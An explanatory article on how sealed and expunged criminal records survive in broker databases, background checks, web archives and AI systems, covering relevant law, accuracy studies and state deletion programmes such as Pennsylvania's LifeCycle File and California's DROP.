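# AI systems that resurface sealed and expunged records about people

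## What it means to erase a record by law, and who keeps copies

A criminal record consists of the documents that police, prosecutors, courts and prisons create about a person, such as arrest reports, booking photographs, docket entries (lines in a court's log of its cases) and judgments. Many countries have rules that close such a record after some years, or after a case that ended without a conviction, so that it no longer keeps the person from getting jobs and housing. The closure applies to official files, but by then copies usually exist in the databases of companies that buy court data, on websites, in newspaper archives, and in the huge collections of web text that developers use to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot or AI search service that draws on one of these copies can reveal a legally closed record to a stranger.

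### Sealing, expungement, spent convictions and name suppression

Sealing hides a record from the public but preserves it, while expungement, in its strict sense, destroys it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Sealing of juvenile court records* (2006) defines expunging a juvenile record as destroying it so that it is "permanently irretrievable", and sealing one as moving it from the main file to a separate file that only the juvenile court can open.

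Most states only seal the records they call expunged, according to the legal explainer *Who Can See Your Expunged Criminal Record?* Connecticut uses the word "erase", but it physically destroys an erased record only after three years and only if its subject asks, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *50-State Comparison*, a survey of state laws. "Erased record" is a handy shorthand for any record the law has sealed, expunged or otherwise closed to the public.

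A sealing order binds the courts and agencies that hold the record, but even they may still use it. Police can consult a sealed conviction in a new investigation, prosecutors can cite it to make a later charge more serious, and an applicant for a job in a school, a nursing home or a police department may still have to disclose it.

An expungement order binds the agencies that it names or that receive notice of it. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *G.D. v. Bernard Kenny and The Hudson County Democratic Organization, Inc* (2011) describes a case in which a judge ordered certain law enforcement and judicial agencies to release nothing about a man's old conviction, except where the law allowed it, and to answer any inquiry by saying that there was no record. The man could also answer as if the arrest had never happened.

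In Britain, by contrast, a conviction becomes "spent" over time, with no order and no change to any file. Under the *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, an adult's fine in England and Wales is spent 12 months after conviction. A prison sentence of a year or less is spent 12 months after it ends, and most sentences of more than four years are spent seven years after they end. A life sentence never becomes spent, nor does a sentence of more than four years for a serious violent, sexual or terrorist offence. Once a conviction is spent, the law treats the person as never having committed the offence. Questions about past convictions are treated as not covering it, and an employer may not dismiss or reject the person because of it, though ministers can make exceptions for particular jobs.

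The 1974 Act restricts employers, courts and officials far more than it restricts publishers. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime mainly for officials, as the media law blog Inforrm (2017) explains. A publisher sued for defamation can still argue that the story was true, unless the person suing proves malice. The Act provides no such defence against claims for misuse of private information or breach of data protection law.

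Name suppression is a court order that forbids anyone in the country to publish a person's identity in connection with a case. In New Zealand, a judge can make one if publication would be likely to cause the defendant extreme hardship, cause a victim undue hardship, endanger someone or put a fair trial at risk. The law automatically suppresses the names of complainants in sexual cases. A person who knowingly or recklessly breaches an order faces up to six months in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to NZ$100,000. Even an unintended breach is an offence, with a fine of up to NZ$50,000 for a company. An order has no force against news outlets abroad, according to *Name suppression*, a guide by Community Law, a network of free legal centres.

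Much depends on what counts as "publishing" a suppressed name. In *ASG v Harlene Hayne, Vice-Chancellor of the University of Otago* (2017), which reached the Supreme Court of New Zealand, a university official attended an employee's sentencing, heard the judge suppress the employee's name, took legal advice and then told a few managers. The Employment Court and the Court of Appeal both found no breach, because the managers had a genuine interest in knowing, and the Supreme Court dismissed the employee's appeal. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot publishes a suppressed name by giving it to one user at a time, because, unlike an official telling colleagues, it can give the same answer to anyone who asks.

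### How many people have a record that the law could close

Nobody has an exact count of Americans with a criminal record. The usual estimate is more than 70 million adults, which Hsu (2026) describes in *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* as an extrapolation from FBI and state data. That estimate includes some people who were arrested but not convicted. The Paper Prisons Initiative, a research project on record clearing, uses 79 million, or about one adult in three.

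*America's Paper Prisons*, by the law professor Colleen Chien, estimated in 2020 that at least 20 to 30 million American adults, or 30 to 40 percent of everyone with a criminal record, could clear their records but had not. Chien applied the states' rules on clearing cases that ended without a conviction to about 60,000 criminal histories and scaled up the result. Most of the histories belonged to people looking for gig work, so the estimate depends on how well they represent everyone with a record. That limitation matters less for her finding that, across several kinds of relief that require an application, fewer than 10 percent of eligible people had received it. Chien attributes the low uptake to cost, complicated procedures, poor court data and many people not knowing they qualify.

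Some states now clear records without anyone having to apply. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these "clean slate" laws, counted fourteen states and Washington, D.C. with such laws as of November 2026 (*State Campaigns*). It counts a state only if its law automatically seals both arrests and misdemeanors. Pennsylvania was the first, in 2018, and Missouri became the fourteenth on July 9, 2026, when Governor Mike Kehoe signed a public safety bill (KRCU, *Kehoe signs 19 bills into Missouri law*, 2026). Using a looser definition, *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025) found that around half of all states automatically restrict at least some records, often only those of cases that ended without a conviction.

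These are counts of laws, and a law can exist for years before it clears any records. Missouri's bill covers convictions for possessing drugs and drug paraphernalia, and the state has until January 1, 2027 to start, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Clean slate expungement bill passes in Missouri*. Washington, D.C. will not begin automatic sealing until October 2029. Utah paused its programme in 2024 to work through a backlog. Connecticut officials had expected to help 80,000 people, but 13,600 had benefited by early 2024. Pennsylvania, however, has cleared some 43 million records belonging to about 1.2 million people.

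When a state computer seals a record automatically, the person may never hear about it and so has no reason to look for leftover copies. Someone who petitions a court at least knows that an order exists and can send it to a website that has a copy.

### One arrest and its copies

In an invented case, police in an American county arrest a woman, Jane Roe, for shoplifting in March 2019. The jail posts her booking photo in its online log, and the court clerk opens a docket entry with her name, date of birth and charge.

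In April a data broker buys the county's docket file in bulk, as it does every month. It resells the data to background-check firms, which write reports for employers and landlords, and to a people-search site, where anyone can pay to see a person's profile. A mugshot site copies the photograph. The local newspaper runs four sentences taken from the police log. Over the summer a crawler, a program that automatically copies web pages, adds the newspaper story and the mugshot page to an archive that AI developers download for training. In September the prosecutor drops the charge, but none of the copies changes. Three years later a judge grants Roe an expungement order like the one in New Jersey.

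| Copy | Does the order reach it? |
|---|---|
| Court docket, police file, jail booking log | Yes, if the order names the agency or the agency receives notice |
| Data broker's database | Not by itself; the broker has to learn of the order and delete its copy |
| Background-check firm's file | Not by itself, though other laws may stop the firm from reporting it |
| People-search profile | Not by itself; some states require online record databases to correct old entries |
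| Mugshot page | Not by itself; many states have laws against sites that charge for removal |
| Newspaper story | No |
| Web crawl | No |

Even a "yes" in this table needs checking. In the New Jersey case, the state's Department of Corrections still listed the conviction on its website in August 2008, more than two years after the judge had expunged it. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Our Mission* warns that people who go through the petition process have to confirm for themselves that each agency has updated its files.

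Private copies are even less certain to be erased. Data brokers may not update their websites after an expungement, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Can a background check include criminal records that have been expunged?* (2019). Some states add their own rules. Colorado, for example, requires background-check companies to leave sealed and expunged records out of their reports. Such rules seem to help. Chien's audit of states that automatically restrict records of cases without a conviction found a restricted record in only about 2 percent of commercial background checks on average. Firms that sell formal reports have a regulator and a reason to keep their data accurate, but a mugshot site or a web-crawl archive may have neither. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center calls getting expunged records off the internet and out of commercial databases "daunting".

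Expungement does not reach the newspaper story because it does not make a true report false. The New Jersey case began in 2007, when opponents of a candidate for the state senate mailed thousands of flyers to voters about the conviction of the candidate's former aide. The aide sued for defamation and invasion of privacy. He made the serious argument that a flyer calling him a convicted man was legally false, because a court had ordered that the arrest be deemed not to have occurred. All seven members of the court rejected it. They held that an expungement order changes what agencies may disclose but not what happened, so truth remained a defence. They also held that he could not reasonably expect privacy in a fact that had been public for so long.

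The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is It Libel to Say Someone Was Convicted of a Crime* (2011) reprints a passage in which the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that the state's expungement statute "cannot banish memories" and does not impose "a regime of silence on those who know the truth". Newspapers need not cut old stories from their archives. In 2025 the court similarly held that the expungement of a police officer's arrest did not stop Jersey City from releasing its internal report about it, according to *CJ Griffin Wins New Jersey Supreme Court Case Against Jersey City* (2025), a notice by Pashman Stein Walder Hayden, the law firm that won the case.

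How far this reasoning applies to AI is debatable. The flyers were political speech about a candidate, which American law protects more strongly than almost any other speech, and a chatbot's answer to a landlord would not obviously get the same protection. The clerk's summary of the ruling also notes that the legislature wrote the expungement statute when old files may have lain in the "practical obscurity" of a file room. A neighbour's memory and a paragraph in a bound newspaper are both hard for a stranger to find. Search engines made the paragraph easier to find, and a system that reads the archive and answers questions about a person by name removes most of the remaining effort. But forbidding such a system to repeat a true newspaper story would come close to the silence that the judges refused to impose.

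### Two routes from a copy to an AI's answer

An AI system can repeat Jane Roe's arrest from its weights or by retrieval.

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers inside it that are set by training. A training program feeds the model text from sources such as the web crawl, has it predict each next word, and after each batch of guesses adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. The program stores no copy of the newspaper story as a file. But if the same sentence about Roe turns up many times, because other sites copied the newspaper, the adjustments can add up until the model completes "Jane Roe was arrested for" with "shoplifting", even without an internet connection. A story that appeared once, about someone nobody else wrote about, usually changes the weights much less, though it can still leave a trace.

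Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into a search query, fetches the matching pages, and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from that text. AI search services work this way, as do many chatbots when a question seems to call for current information. The model needs no prior knowledge of Roe, because it can read the mugshot page.

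A record can remain both on the web and in a model's weights, and removing it from one does not remove it from the other. If the newspaper takes its story down and the mugshot site closes, retrieval finds nothing once search engines drop the dead pages, but the weights of a model that learned the sentence from the 2019 crawl do not change. The developer can instead alter the weights so that the model no longer completes the sentence, a technique called machine unlearning. But if the mugshot page is still online, the next user who asks with web search switched on gets the arrest back in seconds. Even years after the pages are gone and the model has been altered, a developer who trains a new model on the crawl archive can put the record into its weights.

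An output filter, which blocks or rewrites an answer before the user sees it, could in principle cover both routes. But it would need a list of everyone with an erased record, and erasure was meant to keep that information out of circulation.

### Erased, mismatched and invented records

Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that Jane Roe was arrested for shoplifting in 2019. It could be wrong to say this for three different reasons, though people often describe all three as AI "getting it wrong".

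If this is the Jane Roe whom police arrested, the sentence is accurate and the fault is in disclosing it. More accurate AI doesn't help her, because better search and better reading of old archives make the system more likely to find the arrest and link it to the right woman.

The arrest may instead belong to another Jane Roe. Such mismatches are older than AI and arise because courts file records by case, not by person. When the nonprofit Code for America helped Utah prepare for automatic clearing, its software had to estimate which of 3 million records described the same people, allowing for misspelled names and inconsistent formats. It identified 1.2 million individuals, according to Route Fifty's *States are using tech to wipe criminal records clean automatically*. A chatbot that combines two web pages about people with the same name makes a similar guess, often without a date of birth.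 Accuracy does help in this case, because the remedy is a better identity check. The page itself may be lawful.

In other cases, there may have been no arrest at all. Language models produce likely-sounding text, and they sometimes attach a crime to a real person's name without any source document. Taking down web pages can't fix an invented accusation, because no page contains it. The developer can instead change the model, filter its answers or make it check a source before it links anyone to a crime. The injured person's legal position is also simpler in one respect, since the truth defence that defeated the New Jersey aide's claim is not available for a false statement.

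The landlord can't tell these cases apart by reading the answer or by asking the county. The clerk will reply that there is no record of a Jane Roe with that date of birth. That reply is correct if the chatbot made the arrest up or if the arrest was somebody else's. If the arrest was hers, the judge ordered the clerk to give the same reply.

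## A study comparing official records with private background checks for 101 people

Researchers who compare private background reports with official records can see when a company lists a charge that the state does not, but like Jane Roe's landlord, they cannot always tell why.

Sarah Lageson, a sociologist at Rutgers University, and Robert Stewart, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, compared official records with private background checks for 101 people in New Jersey. They published the study in the journal *Criminology* as *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024). It did not involve language models, but it covered people-search profiles, which are web pages. An AI search service that fetches one of these profiles can repeat any errors in it.

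### How they compared the records

Everyone in the sample had a criminal record, according to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website. For each person, the researchers obtained the official state report, or rap sheet, with the arrests, charges and case outcomes that New Jersey had linked to that person's name and fingerprints. They also ordered a background check from a company regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the kind that employers, landlords and schools use, and looked the person up with an unregulated people-search provider. Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, an article from Stewart's university, describes this design. Lageson and Stewart also reviewed the results with the participants and interviewed them about the effects of the errors.

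A false positive was a charge that appeared on a private report but that the participant did not have, and a false negative was a charge the participant had that the report omitted. The table applies these definitions to an invented man whose private report is compared only with his rap sheet.

| Charge | Rap sheet | Private check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug possession, 2012 | Present | Present | Match |
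| Driving while suspended, 2016 | Present | Absent | False negative |
| Shoplifting, 2014, later expunged | Absent | Present | False positive |
| Burglary by a man with a similar name, 2018 | Absent | Present | False positive |

The shoplifting charge and the burglary get the same score, although only the shoplifting charge is his. Someone with only the two documents couldn't tell which charge was his, though he would know immediately.

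The Society Pages describes the errors as missing or wrong convictions, but the study counted charges. Charges are a broader category because many are dismissed and prosecutors often file several over one incident.

### What they found

Lageson and Stewart found that 60 percent of participants had at least one false positive on their regulated check, and 50 percent had at least one on their unregulated report. False negatives were more common, appearing on the regulated checks of 90 percent of participants and the unregulated reports of 92 percent.

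These are shares of people, not of charges. If a company missed one charge in five at random, its reports would lack at least one charge for 36 percent of people with two charges (1 − 0.8²) and 89 percent of people with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So the 90 percent figure does not mean that companies miss nine charges in ten, and people with long records would raise it even if the database were fairly good. Still, an employer needs the whole report on an applicant to be right, and almost all of these reports had at least one error.

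With only 101 participants, the 60 percent figure could also easily be off by ten points in either direction, even if they were a random draw from everyone in New Jersey with a record. The gap between 60 and 50 percent is therefore weak evidence that regulated firms do worse than people-search sites. The more striking result is that they did not do clearly better, even though the law requires them to have reasonable procedures for accuracy. And because every participant had a record, the study can't show how often companies report crimes for people who have no record.

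Some of the false negatives may not be mistakes. Federal law generally bars regulated firms from reporting arrests more than seven years old, but an old arrest can stay on the rap sheet, so a lawful report may look incomplete beside it. This rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the false negatives, because people-search sites face no such limit and missed charges for just as many people.

Stewart mostly blames the way companies match records to people. Police link arrests to people by fingerprints, but the companies use names, aliases and birth dates, and as Stewart told Maryland Today, they end up "lumping people together who are not the same person". A misspelled surname or two swapped digits in a birth date can also cause a company to miss a person's real conviction. Accepting near matches attaches more strangers' charges to people, while requiring exact matches misses more real ones.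 Both errors were common among the participants, which suggests that adjusting the matching rule would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, and that the companies need a better identifier.

Lageson and Stewart also describe how private reports often lack the outcome of a case, a problem that is neither a false positive nor a false negative. If a report lists a charge but not that the prosecutor dropped it, everything in the report may be true, and a landlord may still assume the person was guilty.

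One man interviewed for the study had two drug convictions from decades earlier. Background check companies had also linked him to far more serious crimes, including attempted murder, because he had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a very long record. Stewart said the other man's record had followed the interviewee for decades and helped explain why he struggled to find a decent job.

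In *Background Check Industry Profits Off 'Digital Punishment,' Despite Flawed Data*, an article in the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal, Lageson explains that a person who wants such an entry removed has to pay the court for a paper copy of the case outcome, then take it to the employer and every reporting company involved. If a judge has expunged the case, the clerk may have no file to copy, and the person has to produce the expungement order instead. People whose records were sealed automatically may never have received an order.

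### Charges that the state report did not contain

Lageson calls a charge that exists only in a private database an "orphan record". The Appeal reported some counts while the paper was still under revision, so the final numbers may differ. The orphan records of the 101 people included 113 weapon charges and 14 charges of murder or manslaughter, as well as charges of drug possession, forgery, kidnapping, sexual abuse and child neglect. All three sources agreed on the correct history 8 percent of the time. This is consistent with the published finding that 92 percent of participants had a charge missing from the unregulated report, since at most the other 8 percent could have had three matching histories.

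The counts may sound worse than they are, because a few people can account for many charges. When a company merges a participant's record with a stranger's long one, as happened to the man with the alias, it can add a dozen charges at once. One incident with a gun can lead to several weapon charges. So the fourteen homicide charges don't necessarily mean that companies linked fourteen people to a killing.

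The Appeal calls these entries "phantom crimes" that the databases fabricated, but comparing documents is not enough to show that. A charge may be missing from the state report because it belongs to a stranger. It may also be the participant's own charge, either from another state or a federal court that New Jersey's file does not cover, or from a minor case in which police took no fingerprints and sent nothing to the state. Or the state may have removed the charge because a judge expunged it.

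The type of charge hints at whether an extra charge had been expunged. States rarely allow homicide convictions to be expunged, so a homicide entry probably belongs to someone else or comes from an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. Expungement laws cover drug possession much more often. But the 60 and 50 percent figures do not show how many of the extra charges had been expunged, and the type of charge is not enough to count them.

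State records also contain errors. In a report on a New Jersey government website, Lageson cites federal figures from 2012, when seventeen states had more than 1.8 million case outcomes waiting for full processing. More than half of those states had no final outcome on file for at least 30 percent of arrests. In *Criminal Record Inaccuracies and the Impact of a Record Education Intervention*, Wells, York Cornwell and colleagues (2020) found that 30 percent of their participants' records contained duplicate entries or dismissed charges that should not have been there. Errors were more common for Black and younger people.

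State files can also contain too much. Chien notes that Delaware and Washington preserve expunged and sealed records in their state repositories. If an official report from such a repository still showed an expunged charge, a researcher who treated the report as correct would count a company that had rightly left the charge out as having missed it.

### Measuring erased records directly

Two studies from 2025 come closer to measuring how often erased records reappear. For *The Expungement Process*, Edmonds, Prescott and colleagues (2025) sent a survey to 14,022 people who had sought help with expungement from Project Clean Slate, a Detroit city programme, and 1,439 replied. Among those who said they had received an expungement, 10 percent reported that the conviction had later appeared on at least one background check, 43 percent said it had not, and 47 percent did not know.

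The true share could be higher or lower than 10 percent. Some people who answered "no" may not have applied for anything that involved a check. Among those who knew either way, about one in five had seen the conviction reappear, but that figure may be too high, since a person who loses a job over an old conviction is more likely to find out what was on the report. The respondents also had unusually good help, because the programme's staff follow up with agencies to confirm that they have complied. Edmonds and colleagues expect such problems to be at least as common among people who apply without a lawyer.

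The survey can't establish who was at fault. Michigan's state police have sometimes been slow to remove convictions from the official database after an expungement, and a company that checked it in the meantime would have found the conviction there. About 12 percent of respondents also reported that errors in that database had delayed expungements, for example because charges that prosecutors had dropped years earlier still appeared as pending.

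Chien's audit, which found a restricted record in only about 2 percent of commercial checks, relied on data from one credit reporting agency rather than on anyone's memory. The data covered some 200,000 anonymous checks, mostly on applicants for gig work, from 2017 to mid-2018 and the first half of 2021. Chien took five states that automatically restrict cases without a conviction, translated their laws into rules that software could apply, and looked for entries that should not have appeared. The share of checks with such an entry ranged from 0.1 percent in South Carolina to 5.3 percent in Nebraska. In a comparison group of states without these laws, about 35 percent of checks contained cases of the same kind.

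The 2 percent average makes the laws look more effective than they are, because many of the people checked had no records eligible to be hidden. Chien's before-and-after figures are more useful. In Pennsylvania, charges that the law would restrict fell from 7.2 percent of all charges before it took effect to 2.1 percent afterwards. In Nebraska, the share of incidents that the law would restrict fell from 16.0 to 5.3 percent. If the people checked before and after were similar, about three in ten eligible records were still visible in Pennsylvania and about a third in Nebraska.

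Some of those failures began in the courts. Other researchers had found 400 Pennsylvania court records online that the state should have hidden. When Chien looked them up on the court system's website between July and September 2024, 48 percent were still there. That rate applies only to records already known to have been wrongly left online, but a background-check company that copied the site accurately would have copied the records that remained. Clerks also record the same outcome in many ways, including misspellings such as "dismisse", which makes it harder for software to recognise cases it should hide.

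Chien's 2 percent is compatible with Lageson and Stewart's 60 percent. Chien looked for one narrow kind of entry, while Lageson and Stewart counted any charge that did not belong, and everyone in their sample had a record. Together, the studies suggest that private reports are often wrong and that erased records account for a small part of the errors, at least where a state hides them automatically. This may not hold for every company, since a firm that gives its data to a researcher may be more careful than most, and Chien's data did not cover convictions or people-search sites.

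### Tenant screening and the industry's reply

Lawsuits can show where a particular reappearing record came from, but not how often erased records reappear. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home*, an October 2020 investigation, drew on hundreds of federal lawsuits from the previous ten years against companies that screen tenants for landlords. The reporters found dozens of renters who alleged that they had lost a home because of mistakes about their criminal records. Some said that a company had reported an expunged conviction, and others that it had listed one charge as several or a traffic ticket as a crime.

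One woman alleged that two senior living centres had rejected her over two old arrests that had been expunged. RealPage, the screening company, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the class action she led, though a settlement is not a finding that her allegations were true. Another renter, who had served time in an Arizona prison, said his report contained three felony convictions that had since been expunged and 26 felonies he had never committed. According to his lawsuit, which was pending when the article appeared, the company took its data from the prison system's public inmate search rather than from the courts. The 26 "felonies" were prison disciplinary write-ups. If he is right, the expungement cleared the court's copy but left the prison's copy online for anyone to collect.

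Some complaints of this kind fail. A court dismissed one woman's charge after she completed probation, and a screening company reported it almost 20 years later. She lost her lawsuit in 2018 because a federal judge ruled that her guilty plea amounted to a conviction that the company could report.

Lawsuits probably reveal only a small share of the errors, since a renter has to find out what the report contained and then find a lawyer. But when a company applies a faulty rule to everyone, one case can expose thousands of errors. The Appeal describes a suit alleging that Inflection Risk Solutions, which ran background checks for Airbnb, had labelled misdemeanors as felonies. The company settled for $4 million, to be shared among nearly 40,000 people.

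Eric Ellman, senior vice president of the Consumer Data Industry Association, the trade group for several of the screening companies, told The Markup that the group's members report facts as courthouses provide them, regularly update their court data, and leave out sealed or expunged information "if they know that the record is sealed or expunged". A federal appeals court is now considering whether a company that reports a sealed record breaches its legal duty of accuracy, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) has filed a brief arguing that this can be a breach.

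Ellman's reply is partly convincing. Chien's Pennsylvania records show that courts themselves sometimes leave sealed cases in public view, and a company has no obvious way to spot them. But if the Arizona allegations are true, at least one member was not relying on courthouses at all. To keep the promise to leave out sealed records, a company also has to know which records are sealed, and courts often expunge a case by removing it from the public file. A company that bought the docket in April and finds the case gone in October can't tell from that alone whether a judge expunged it or the new file is incomplete. If the company buys only new cases each month, it won't notice that the case is gone.

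## How news of an expungement reaches the companies that sell records

Data brokers often say they report expunged cases because they don't know a court has expunged them, according to Community Legal Services, a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia. One of its lawyers warns clients that a case they think is gone everywhere can still turn up on a background check from a company that missed the order.

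A court can keep expunged records from remaining in the databases of companies that buy its data by sending them a list of cases to delete, or by making them replace their whole copy periodically. If it does neither, people have to contact each company themselves.

### Pennsylvania's list of cleared cases

Pennsylvania's courts supply case records in bulk to subscribers. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Requests for Bulk Distribution of Electronic Case Records*, they are to grant requests for public data when they have the resources. The courts also send subscribers the "LifeCycle File", a kind of list they pioneered, which flags cases that private companies must remove from their background-check databases.

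Community Legal Services' *Get Ready, Get Set* (2019) describes how an automatically sealed case gets into the LifeCycle File. The courts search their database for cases that look eligible and send the results to the State Police, who report any that are ineligible or don't match their own data. The courts tell the county courts to issue sealing orders for the rest. They then remove the public dockets, put a warning in their database against releasing the cases, and add them to the file.

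Under the agreement that Chien cites, subscribers must collect data from the courts every week, apply the newest version of the file, and require anyone who receives their records to delete expunged cases. Chien thinks this deters companies better than lawsuits do, because a company can treat a settlement as a cost of doing business but may have little left to sell if it loses access to court data.

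Automatic sealing also covers too many records for officials to mail each order to every company with a copy, so a computer file suits it better. In the summer of 2019, Pennsylvania officials began removing more than 3 million charges over a single weekend and planned to do the same every month for a year, as Erdley reported in *Millions of records sealed in Pennsylvania criminal justice reform effort*.

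Community Legal Services says that the list "usually works". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the organisation helped to design the sealing law. It also represents people whose expunged cases reappear, so it would probably notice if the list failed often. Chien's before-and-after figures for Pennsylvania are consistent with this judgement, but they can't isolate the list's effect, because a company that didn't use the list would show the same improvement if it bought a fresh copy of the docket after the courts had removed the cases. The share of restricted charges also rose slightly in the period after the law took effect, though the sample was small.

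Checking compliance is harder. Pennsylvania requires annual audits of automatic clearing, but Chien notes that these audits cover agencies' plans and procedures, not whether particular cases have disappeared. The courts can cut off a company only if they find out that it kept a sealed case. The person best placed to tell them is an applicant who sees the case on a report and happens to know it was sealed.

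The file also can't help with cases that the courts have failed to seal. The 400 records that Chien rechecked came from a much larger set that researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab collected in 2022 from the court websites of four Pennsylvania counties. They found more than 200,000 charges, in over 100,000 cases, that met the rules for automatic sealing but were still public. A company that reported one of those charges would have been following the official data.

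Community Legal Services had predicted some of these failures. In 2019 about 2.8 million older Philadelphia cases lacked a grade, the label that shows how serious an offence is. Software can't apply a rule about misdemeanors to a case without one. The law then also excluded convictions with unpaid fines and costs. The organisation estimated that this would block three out of four otherwise eligible convictions in Philadelphia unless the courts wrote off old debts.

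The sealing orders did not bind the FBI either. In 2019 it was still reporting sealed Pennsylvania cases to schools, casinos and other employers with access to its checks, without indicating that they were sealed.

### Ohio's rule and its short-lived clearinghouse

An Ohio rule quoted in Court News Ohio's *How Clean Are 'Clean Slates'?* requires anyone who receives court records in bulk and redistributes them to keep them current and delete sealed and expunged cases. But federal law sets no schedule for updates, and many companies get a new copy of a court's records only about once a year.

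A retired man in central Ohio took a job to help pay for his daughter's college. Three days into training, his employer fired him over a marijuana possession conviction that was more than 15 years old and that a court had sealed. He still had the sealing order, and staff at a court help centre in Franklin County then helped him write to the background-check company. The letter went to only that company, and others may have had the same record. Lawyers who help people in his position compare the work to Whac-A-Mole, because the record can turn up at another company after one has removed it.

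In 2017 Ohio's legislature tried a central clearinghouse. Courts sent their orders to a private company chosen by the attorney general, and the company told background-check firms which records to remove. During 2018, 205 courts made 2,597 submissions, about 13 per court. The attorney general's report on the pilot listed many complaints from court clerks, and the legislature repealed the programme at the end of that year.

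The different results probably have a lot to do with how the two states store their data. Pennsylvania has had a single statewide court database since the early 2000s, so one office can produce the whole list by running a query. Ohio's clearinghouse depended on hundreds of clerks sending in orders as an extra task. Pennsylvania also attaches its list to the sale of the data, which gives companies a reason to read it.

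People elsewhere can send their own orders to a private Expungement Clearinghouse, which Community Legal Services recommends as one way to reach commercial screeners. This works only for someone who has an order and knows the service exists.

### Virginia's paid register

Virginia began automatic sealing in July 2026, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *Virginia’s Clean Slate Implementation Started This July* (2026). Virginia's rules for record sellers are stricter than Pennsylvania's in several ways. The Code of Virginia's *Dissemination of criminal history records and traffic history records* requires any company in the business of collecting or distributing Virginia criminal records to register with the State Police to receive sealing orders electronically. The company must acknowledge each order and promptly delete the record, which means it may not distribute the record but may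 keep a copy to resolve disputes. Every report must also give the date when the company collected the record and warn that a court may have sealed it since.

A company that breaks the rules owes the person $1,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, and the state can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. But registering costs $30,000 a year, according to the Virginia State Police's *Business Screening Services Seal Order Notification Program*. That is three cents a report for a company that sells a million Virginia reports a year but ten dollars a report for one that sells 3,000, so a small website may be tempted to ignore the register and risk being sued.

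Virginia also forbids registered companies to share or resell the notices, and requires them to erase each notice once they have deleted the record. These rules exist because a file of notices would list the people whose records the state wants to hide. But a registered company then can't forward a notice to warn a customer who bought the same record last year. That customer has to register and pay to get the notices itself. Pennsylvania, by contrast, requires its subscribers to pass the duty to delete on to their customers.

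Each state's notices cover only its own cases, so a company that sells reports nationwide has to follow each state's system separately. *Beyond Confidentiality* (Gaines, 2023) adds that an employer in one state may ask about and use a record that another state has cleared, unless the employer's state forbids it.

### How long a cleared case stays on sale

If a state clears 10,000 cases a month, and a company with copies of all of them learns of each clearing after 45 days on average, the company is still selling about 15,000 cleared cases at any moment. That is the number cleared per month multiplied by the average delay in months.

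How long a company takes to remove an expunged record depends on how often it updates its data. If courts clear cases evenly through the year and the company acts as soon as it gets new data, the average delay is half the time between updates.

| How the company updates | Average delay | Cleared cases still on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a list every week | 3.5 days | About 1,200 |
| Buys a fresh copy every month | 15 days | 5,000 |
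| Buys a fresh copy every year | 6 months | 60,000 |

Subscribers to Pennsylvania's weekly collection belong in the first row, at least in theory. Connecticut's law fits the second row. According to Chien, it requires buyers of criminal records to purchase updated data every month, or on another schedule that the courts set, before they disclose anything, and to permanently delete erased cases. The third row describes the Ohio companies that copy court records once a year.

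People can lose jobs and homes because of these delays. In the RealPage case, the tenant-screening company reported a renter's expunged arrests more than six months after they had disappeared from all public records, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Monthly updates would have caught the expungement much sooner.

The table assumes that every cleared case eventually leaves the company's database. But suppose the company has already resold 5 percent of the cases to firms that never receive a notice. Those firms gain 500 cleared cases every month and never remove any. After 30 months they have 15,000, as many as the company with the 45-day delay. The number keeps growing, and faster notices to the company would not reduce it.

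An expunged case that stays on sale for 45 days can hurt someone who applies for a job or a flat in that time. If a small reseller keeps the case forever, it can come up in any search for the rest of the person's life.

### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where residents can, without a court order, tell every registered data broker at once to delete their personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, opened the platform on January 1, 2026. More than 300,000 people had signed up by June 2, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026).

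CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP hashes the details a person enters in a request, converting them into codes that are hard to turn back into the original text. The same detail always produces the same code, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches without receiving a readable list of names. Optional details such as a vehicle identification number make a match more likely. A broker whose records contain only a misspelled surname and an old address may find no match, because even a one-letter difference produces an unrelated code.

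Brokers have had to process these requests since August 1, 2026. According to *DROP Is Now Live*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they must check the platform at least every 45 days, and then have 45 days to delete the matching information, stop selling it or report that they found no match. A request that arrives just after a broker has checked could therefore take almost 90 days to process. Brokers must also keep a list of people who asked for deletion, so they don't collect or resell the same information again.

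There is little evidence so far on how much data brokers have deleted. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), from October, describes brokers as processing requests. The agency plans to review what brokers did in the first 90 days, which ended in late October, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Its enforcement has focused on companies that failed to register, which matters because DROP sends requests only to registered brokers. A Virginia company agreed to honour DROP requests and pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

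Older evidence suggests that many brokers will need watching. In a 2026 study reported by TechInformed, only 9.2 percent of 522 registered California brokers met all the state's transparency rules. The researchers also tested how 250 brokers handled consumer requests and found that 43 percent made it impossible for consumers to use all their legal rights. DROP lets people bypass the brokers' request forms, but it still relies on the same companies to search their own databases honestly.

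A broker that fully complies with the law may still keep a court record. Brokers do not have to delete information that the government makes available to the public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If Jane Roe now lives in California and uses DROP, a people-search site might have to delete her phone number and its estimate of her income, but it could keep the arrest record it copied from the county docket.

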